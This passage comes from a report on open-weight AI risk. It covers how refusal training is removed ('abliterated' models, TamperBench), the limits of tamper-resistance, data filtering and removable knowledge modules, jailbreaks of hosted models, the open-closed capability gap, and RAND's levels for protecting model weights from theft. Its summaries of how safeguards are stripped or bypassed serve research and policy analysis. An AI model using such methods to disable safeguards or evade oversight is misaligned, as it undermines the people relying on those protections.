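| Monitoring and account bans | The developer's service | They do not apply to private copies |
| Later corrections | The developer's service | Users can ignore them |
| Refusal training | The weights | It stays until someone retrains or alters the model |
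| Missing knowledge | The weights | It stays until someone teaches or supplies the knowledge |

Refusal training and a lack of dangerous knowledge are both safeguards within a model's weights, but refusal training is the weaker one. A model trained to refuse has usually learned the dangerous material and then learned to decline questions about it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes the view that such training is often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. If that is right, an attacker only has to remove the refusals, whereas a model that never learned the material would have to be taught it.

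### Removing refusals

People who alter a model's weights so that it stops refusing call the result "abliterated". CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under that word on Hugging Face in autumn 2026. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security firm Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Özcan and colleagues counted hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss within months of its release.

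The 8,000 probably include many conversions of the same few models, and the count doesn't indicate who uses them or why. It does show that an attacker rarely needs to know how to remove refusals, because someone else has usually done it and shared the result.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusals hold up under nine kinds of tampering in each of 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had hardened. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge and reasoning test.

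For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Most of the models were small, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 after training on 64 examples, so its size did not protect it.

The 90% rule makes these results more meaningful, because when the researchers dropped it, some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but had lost most of their ability. One fell from 59% to 18% on the general test. Even with the rule, the scores measure how easily refusals can be removed, but the resulting harm depends on what the model knows. A convincing answer may be wrong, and a model that never knew how to make a pathogen cannot explain it after losing its refusals.

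Refusals can also disappear by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that training on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, usually with little loss of ability. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents may therefore weaken the safeguards.

### Training models to resist tampering

In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone retraining the model for harmful purposes, then adjusts the weights so that this retraining works less well. The researchers hoped this would make it hard to undo the model's refusals or restore its missing abilities, even for someone who has the weights.

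Later tests were disappointing. Hossain and colleagues attacked a TAR model released by the method's inventors and found that its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than that of the unprotected version. But the TAR model scored about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the unprotected one. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. When the researchers applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and not at all on the other two. Six other defences did no better overall, and two of them destroyed most of the Llama models' ability without making them safe.

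Inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Outsiders who attack the same defences break them much sooner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the best methods for making a model forget dangerous material withstand several hundred steps at most. Independent results deserve more weight because an inventor who tests a few attacks can easily miss the one that works. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that none reliably makes a model truly forget when an adversary may have access to it.

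These defences may still prevent accidents. One carefully tuned defence cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack, which used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. That would help a company that fine-tunes a model on a dataset with some harmful examples in it, but the same defence failed against the full-strength attack.

### Filtering the training data

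The more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A program searched the training documents for terms common in research relevant to biological threats. The strictest version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In another version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

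The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore this knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the other defences.

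Casper said in the university's announcement of the study that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" (University of Oxford, 2025). The study is more cautious. O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. Their attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent.

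Good teaching material is more expensive. The dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used for the attack cost over $200,000 to make, including its accompanying tests, and it covers only fairly harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. Teaching a model actual weapons knowledge would require experts to write or select the text. That is a serious obstacle for a lone amateur, but it would not stop the attacker OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss, who had specialised data and millions of dollars.

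An attacker can also put the facts the model lacks into the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Another defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the text and retrained the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text can read it without a model. A novice might still want the model to explain it.

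Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering had little effect in gpt-oss. They suspect that whether filtering works depends on how it is done, which is hard to compare because developers seldom publish how much data they removed.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested a method that removes individual words and word parts, rather than whole documents, from training data, with medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtering made learning to predict medical text about 7,000 times less efficient, and the effect grew with model size. This is encouraging, but developers now publish models hundreds of times larger, and tests at that scale would be more conclusive.

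### Removable modules

Filtering removes knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer that wanted one model with virology and one without would have to train both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get both from one training run. Amodei cited this work, by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, in his July statement.

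Their method, called GRAM, adds small groups of artificial neurons to every layer of the model, with one group, called a module, for each sensitive subject. The virology module learns from every virology text, while the shared part learns from only some, about half in the main experiment. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can keep the module for vetted users, or delete it before publishing the weights.

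The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for private code. With four modules that can each be on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. They measured what remained after deletion with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = *s* / *S*

*S* is the total number of training steps an ordinary model took, and *s* is the number of steps after which it predicted text on the subject as well as the altered model does. A ratio of 1 means the altered model has lost nothing, and the lower the ratio, the more it has lost.

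Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out from the start. When only half the training texts had subject labels, GRAM did better than filtering, with an average ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects compared with 0.85. This matters because any real filter will miss some documents. The researchers think a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled texts on its subject, but they have not confirmed this.

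A model with a ratio of 0.60 is still far from ignorant of virology. Part of the ratio reflects general command of language, which helps a model predict a virology paper even without knowledge of virology. The ratio fell as the models grew, but the largest had 5 billion parameters, compared with 816 billion for Muse Spark Open. The test of whether an attacker could restore the knowledge used only about half a million tokens, roughly a 600th of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a heavier attack to recover some of the knowledge, and they do not know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would weaken the separation.

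Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody has yet shown that the method would protect a model capable enough to be worth attacking. If it works at full scale, open developers could publish a model without the ability that failed a mandatory test, which would ease the main difficulty such testing creates for them.

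### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in few documents, which would explain why it worked for biology when other teams had little success with toxic language. A model can learn to be rude from almost any text, but it is unlikely to guess a laboratory technique it has never read about.

Hacking relies heavily on ordinary computing knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) examined 128 questions from a widely used test of dangerous hacking knowledge and judged that 20 of them covered nothing dangerous. One asked which command changes a file's permissions. A filter strict enough to stop a model from answering that question would also make the model a poor assistant for anyone who runs a server.

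The other 108 questions did test knowledge that a filter might reasonably remove. But hacking takes more than knowing facts about known attacks. A model that reads code well can notice a missing security check whether someone is using it to repair the program or break into it, and AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming. Casper and colleagues still list it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

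GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted such papers without the module. A model could do badly at that and still find flaws in software, so the results don't show whether removing the module takes away that ability.

An attacker can also restore hacking skill without expensive expert text, because a computer can grade each attempt automatically. This may be difficult in practice, since OpenAI's hostile training improved gpt-oss's hacking very little, but an attacker would have a better start with a model that is already an excellent programmer. A developer might therefore be able to publish a strong general model with its most dangerous biology knowledge removed, but to keep hacking skill from attackers it may have to either publish a weaker programmer or keep the weights private.

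*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested another way of confining knowledge to removable weights. Even in biology, it found a trade-off between removing that knowledge and keeping what the model knew about other subjects.

### Jailbreaks of closed models

Defenders of open weights reply that closed models are not safe either. Jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get a model to answer what it would normally refuse, work without access to the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which calls for investment in safeguards for open models, accepts that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable. Anthropic also describes its own safeguards as imperfect. Letting customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service adds another risk, because researchers have used such services to remove refusals.

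The reply is correct, but the effort differs. The British government's December 2025 summary of AISI's work reported that testers had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined. It also said the time they took to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Those testers were specialists, whereas an amateur can simply download an abliterated open model.

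Open models can also be jailbroken. Mindgard jailbroke Kimi 2.6 in a week without changing its weights. The firm told Moonshot what it had found but had received no answer when CBS News reported the case.

An imperfect filter is more useful when the developer monitors accounts and can ban attackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt to get past a filter has a 1% chance of success, and that each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker then has about a 17% chance of succeeding before the ban. On a private copy of the model with the same filter, the attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds, with no risk of a ban. But an attacker who can open ten accounts on the hosted service has about an 84% chance of success there, so bans achieve little unless the developer verifies its customers' identities.

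Bypassing safeguards also gains an attacker less on a hosted service, because the developer may notice the harmful conversation afterwards, close the account and block the method. But the attacker keeps any complete and correct answer received before then, so a closed model may protect little better than an open one when the attacker needs only one short answer. It protects much better against a long project, such as weeks of troubleshooting in a laboratory, because the attacker has to avoid detection the whole time.

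Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models as a key evidence gap and notes that their robustness is hard to test reliably. A developer that relied on these safeguards to release a dangerous model would learn of a failure only after the weights were public.

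## How soon open models match closed ones

If the safeguards in published weights are unreliable, a developer can still keep a dangerous model from the public by withholding its weights. This works only until another developer publishes a model with the same ability. The open-closed gap, which is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, limits how much time a developer gains by withholding. Estimates of the gap from 2026 range from about three to ten months, mostly because researchers used different tests.

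### Gaps on general benchmarks

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which no model had been clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch had found an average gap of three months.

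The size of the gap depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark results, so a model that was probably slightly worse could still qualify. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 counted as matching Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, even though Kimi scored 151.6 in April 2026 and Gemini had scored 153.5. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average gap grew to six months.

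Developers who train on public tests, or on questions like them, can make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions are meant to stay secret. It measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing so. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones.

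Part of that difference may come from the testing. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting firms, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped closed models. But the researchers suspect the gap is even wider in ordinary work, because closed developers learn from more business customers and focus less on benchmarks.

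The same researchers found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published its R1 model, and has grown since. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims, however, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Both accounts can be right, because an open model can be further behind the frontier than its predecessor was and still be the first one good enough for a particular job, whether legal or criminal.

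### Gaps in hacking ability

In July 2026 AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on its simulated company network, The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. On the network it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4–7 months based on these results, down from 6–10 months for models released in most of 2025.

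The upper figure understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the comparison. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

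Open models can partly make up for lower ability with lower prices. AISI estimates that a full attempt on the network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Claude Opus model. An attacker could make roughly 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude Opus. The extra attempts help if the model occasionally succeeds, but not if there is a step it can never complete.

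### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27, according to Anzen Research, which audited the model. Moonshot's description of the model, *Kimi K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active at a time. At four bits each, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, too much for the two Mac Studios that can hold Muse Spark Open.

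Moonshot AI's own tests suggested that Kimi K3 had caught up with the best closed models on some academic questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the company reported scores of 93.5 for Kimi K3, 92.6 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Government testers at AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a much larger difference in hacking ability in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The average ExploitBench score for the closed models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

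| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench flaws that the model used to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones (32 steps) | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, so its true success rate at that stage is probably below about 7%. It still had the highest benchmark score of the open models compared, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%.

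UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they called their findings preliminary. They turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The security company Irregular later ran its own copy of Kimi K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did well on short technical tasks, including some browser attacks, so the model's poor ExploitBench result does not mean it is weak at hacking in general.

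A single test can give two different estimates of the gap. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps through The Last Ones, barely more than the 16 averaged by Claude Opus 4.6, a model more than five months older. But Kimi K3 also completed the whole network once, a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. The average better indicates what a typical attempt would achieve, but the single success matters more if an attacker can keep trying.

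### Later models and sudden jumps

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after training it specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which draws on several hacking benchmarks combined by Epoch, put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Training on one kind of task can bring a model to the frontier on that task while it remains behind on others.

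By December, measurements of Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also disagreed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on an index from Artificial Analysis, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt that index so that developers could not train on most of the test, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

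An open model can also trail closed models by only a few days but by many points. The gap in days is the time since a closed model reached the open model's score, and the gap in points is the current difference in scores. If closed models have just improved sharply, the gap in points will be large even though the open model matches a recent closed model.

The published figures cover only closed models that open ones have already caught, so they are a poor guide to how long a new model will stay unmatched. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability. If open models continued to follow that trend six months behind, they would need about 13 months to match Mythos. They may make a similar jump, but AISI warns that its results do not predict whether they will.

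### Published research and cheaper training

Most open developers have far less computing power than the leading closed ones. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how such companies stay within months of the frontier.

Open developers catch up partly by copying ideas. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something is possible helps even when the details are secret, because a company can commit money without fearing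 that the problem has no solution.

A shortage of computing power also forces companies to find methods that need less of it. Epoch roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for o1. But Ho doubts that copying and efficiency can close a tenfold gap. Richer companies can also copy poorer ones, especially those that publish their work, and can run more experiments. Copying takes time too. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

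### Distillation

Distillation can save a developer more because a rival has already paid to train the stronger model. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Even if they are right, some distillation may have taken place. Account records can help show who collected answers and how many, but not how much worse the resulting models would have been without those answers.

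Ho estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 using about 4 billion tokens, so the amount of text was probably not the limiting factor. In experiments with R1, smaller models absorbed less of its ability. R1 itself scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while the distilled models scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion, and 33.8% with 1.5 billion.

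Ho concludes from this and other evidence, which he calls patchy, that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. With a fourfold cut, for example, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power could train as if it had four-tenths. Savings can be much larger for a narrow skill. On one mathematics benchmark, distillation reduced the computation needed by a factor of a hundred or more, which is a reason not to judge a distilled model by a single test.

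Distillation also has limits. To reason well on long tasks, a model usually needs training by trial and error, and developers have to build their own exercises for that. Closed developers can hide their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described new defences against distillation in October 2026. Closed developers can also reserve their strongest models for themselves or selected customers, so that rivals have to distil from weaker ones. Withholding a model from general use may therefore delay open models from catching up, as well as protect the model in the meantime.

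### Chip export controls

Amodei expects tighter chip controls to preserve the American lead, because more computing power generally produces better models and China makes few advanced chips. He says in Anthropic's July statement that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. He also wants the government to stop chip smuggling, and says tighter controls would slow the training of models that are outside American jurisdiction.

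Some recent events support him. After the American government tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, Z.ai reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the chip rules and new defences against distillation could together widen the gap to as much as nine months. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be growing.

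Critics think the controls will work only for a while. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called them a failure in May 2025 because they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia loses sales to the controls and Anthropic gains from a longer lead, so neither company is a neutral judge. DeepSeek is now adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and other companies have obtained foreign chips through smugglers or rented them abroad. Ho thinks the gap between Chinese and American models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but he is much less sure about the longer term.

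Chip controls also affect only some open developers. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia can buy as many advanced chips as they can afford and publish whatever they train. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was almost twice as far behind the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so access to chips alone doesn't bring an open model close. But if a large American company decided to publish its best model, the gap could disappear no matter how well the controls worked in China.

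### What a delay is worth

Suppose that software maintainers need six months to repair the flaws that a new closed model can find, and that they start on the day of its release. Let *R* be the repair time and *G* the open-closed gap. The period in which attackers can use an equally capable open model against unrepaired software is

exposure = *R* − *G*, or zero if *G* is longer than *R*.

If open models match closed ones after four months, a six-month repair programme leaves two months of exposure. If they take seven months, the repairs finish with a month to spare. Both gaps lie within AISI's range, so its measurement does not show whether the repairs would finish in time. If maintainers get access to the model a month late, the exposure in the first case grows to three months, and the second case has no margin.

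A well-staffed project can fix flaws in much less than six months. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026 with the help of Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better models and partly to better ways of directing them and sorting real flaws from false reports. A volunteer who maintains a small program alone may not be able to work through so many reports.

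Users also take time to install fixes. If they install a fix at an even rate over six months, a third of them are still exposed when an open model arrives after four months. For this reason, Mozilla usually keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after fixing it.

An open model may not need to find flaws itself, because repairs can reveal them to attackers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox repairs, and the model built working attacks from 8 of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a later experiment, from October 2026, in which the open model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, using repairs that were public but had not yet reached users. A closed model's discoveries can therefore help people with a weaker open model as soon as maintainers start to repair the flaws. In that case, the time between a repair's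 publication and its installation matters more than the gap between open and closed models.

The delay before open models catch up is useful only if people act during it. In *a year to fix security*, jyn describes how closed developers have given selected defenders early access through programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Scott Alexander expects closed models to stay about six months ahead. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that this lead would give people time to prepare for dangerous open models if the closed ones are themselves under control. He also thinks that the public dislikes preparing for threats and that governments will restrict open models only after criminals have done serious damage with them. If he is right, much of the six months will go unused.

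### Whether the gap will last

All these estimates depend on open developers continuing to publish their best models, and companies have often changed their minds about whether to publish. Baidu, a Chinese search company that had favoured closed models, published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1. According to Ho, Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases. Moonshot and the French company Mistral were still publishing strong models in late 2026.

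If a leading open developer stopped publishing its models, the gap would widen at once, even though the developer could still build models as good as before. For example, if Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed and Ergo had been the best remaining open model, the gap would have been 177 days instead of 93 on Raschka's figures. That extra lead could also disappear quickly if the developer started publishing again.

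Open developers may also start to hold models back for safety. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. A two-week delay allows more testing but adds little to the gap of several months between closed and open models.

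Closed developers could pull further ahead by using their own models for research. Ho thinks this advantage is still modest but expects it to grow within a few years, since companies with more computing power can run more copies of better models. The public figures might not show the change, because Epoch can only compare models with enough published test results. A closed developer that kept its best model for internal use could have a much longer lead than outside measurements show.

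## Whether laboratories can keep weights from being stolen

A closed model's lead over open ones gives defenders time only while its weights stay secret. If a thief steals and publishes them, anyone can get the model immediately, and defenders lose the months they would have had to prepare. Jason Clinton told VentureBeat in 2023 that he spent almost half his time at Anthropic protecting the one file that held Claude's weights.

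### RAND's security levels

Developers and their critics usually measure protection against theft on a scale from the think tank RAND. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These methods include guessing passwords, exploiting outdated software, bribing or blackmailing employees, tapping cables and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

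RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
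| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, approval by several people, monitoring of staff |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights during use |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

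Each level includes the measures of those below it. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A system needs two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state's hackers may know of many software flaws that nobody else has discovered.

RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed rules for reaching it. The rules are meant to protect against an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and to make it possible for laboratories to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

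RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed completely about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The measures in the upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

The levels also become harder to meet as attackers improve. A criminal group with a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra might carry out attacks that only an intelligence agency could have managed in 2024. A laboratory that met SL3 in 2024 would then have to strengthen its defences to stay at that level.

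### Limiting who can reach the weights

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company limits access to a few dozen people. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each employee with access has a 0.1% chance per year of giving in to a bribe or threat. With 500 such employees, the chance that at least one gives in is about 39%. With 20 employees, it is 2%. If nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval, a thief needs two of them, and the chances fall to about 9% and 0.02%. These figures assume that employees give in independently. A spy agency that recruits one employee may get help recruiting the next, so the real protection would be weaker.

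Most researchers can work without being able to copy the model's weights. They can send requests to the model, or fine-tune it, through an interface that never returns the weights. A company that builds such an interface can reduce direct access to the weights without shutting people out of the research.

A model's weights have to be readable somewhere while it runs. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted until they reach a protected part of the chip, so someone who has taken over the rest of the computer can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the computer's main processor for part of the protection in 2026, and commercial versions were not designed to withstand physical attacks on the chip.

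### Limiting outgoing data

The size of the weights makes them easier to protect than most secrets. A developer can install hardware that lets only a certain amount of data leave the building per second, so that even an undetected intruder needs a long time to get the whole file out:

time in seconds = 8 × file size in bytes / limit in bits per second

For a file of 816 gigabytes, the size of Muse Spark Open at one byte per weight, the limits work out as follows.

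| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the file out |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.8 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 7.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 76 days |
| 0.2 megabits per second | About a year |

A thief who first compressed each weight to four bits would halve these times, though the model would lose some quality. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the door, so the higher levels also call for guards and searches.

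Making the theft take a week helps only if someone notices it within that week. RAND points out that most intrusions by the most capable attackers go undiscovered for years. A developer that doubts it can detect such an intruder needs a limit nearer the bottom of the table.

Low bandwidth limits are practical for a laboratory's own staff because text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, 0.2 megabits per second is enough for roughly 125 researchers who each receive 50 tokens a second. A commercial service with 100,000 simultaneous users at the same speed would need 160 megabits per second. A thief could copy the weights in about 11 hours using that entire connection, or in 47 days by hiding the theft in 1% of the traffic.

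This helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about the measure. Some called it extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The first view can be accurate for a model that only employees use, and the second for one that serves the public. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the protected area.

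### Where the leading laboratories stand

Laboratories don't publish their security levels, the speaker noted in *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker added that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, which would fall short even of SL2.

Attack Surface AI's more recent *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) gives a higher estimate, putting the leading companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. Anthropic, for instance, allows only approved programs to run on its machines and limits outgoing data. But it enforces the data limit through network settings, which an intruder with enough control could change, whereas SL4 requires the limit to be enforced in hardware.

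Attack Surface AI also lists several lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026. A misconfigured website system revealed the existence of Mythos Preview early, the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code product, and unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what may be the last of these incidents. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

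Nobody took weights in these incidents, and a company may guard its weights much better than its contractors' accounts. The contractor incident is still discouraging, because Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip after several weeks. A thief could have finished copying the weights in that time, even with transfers limited to 10 megabits per second.

A company may protect its weights better than it has promised, but outsiders cannot hold it to more than its written commitments. AI Lab Watch, which monitors developers' safety policies, judged that OpenAI's security commitments amounted to SL2 or slightly better. It found that Google DeepMind recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, with SL4 reserved for models that do AI research with almost no human involvement. Nevo objects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that substantially helps someone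 cause mass casualties. A crime syndicate or a dishonest employee could defeat SL2.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

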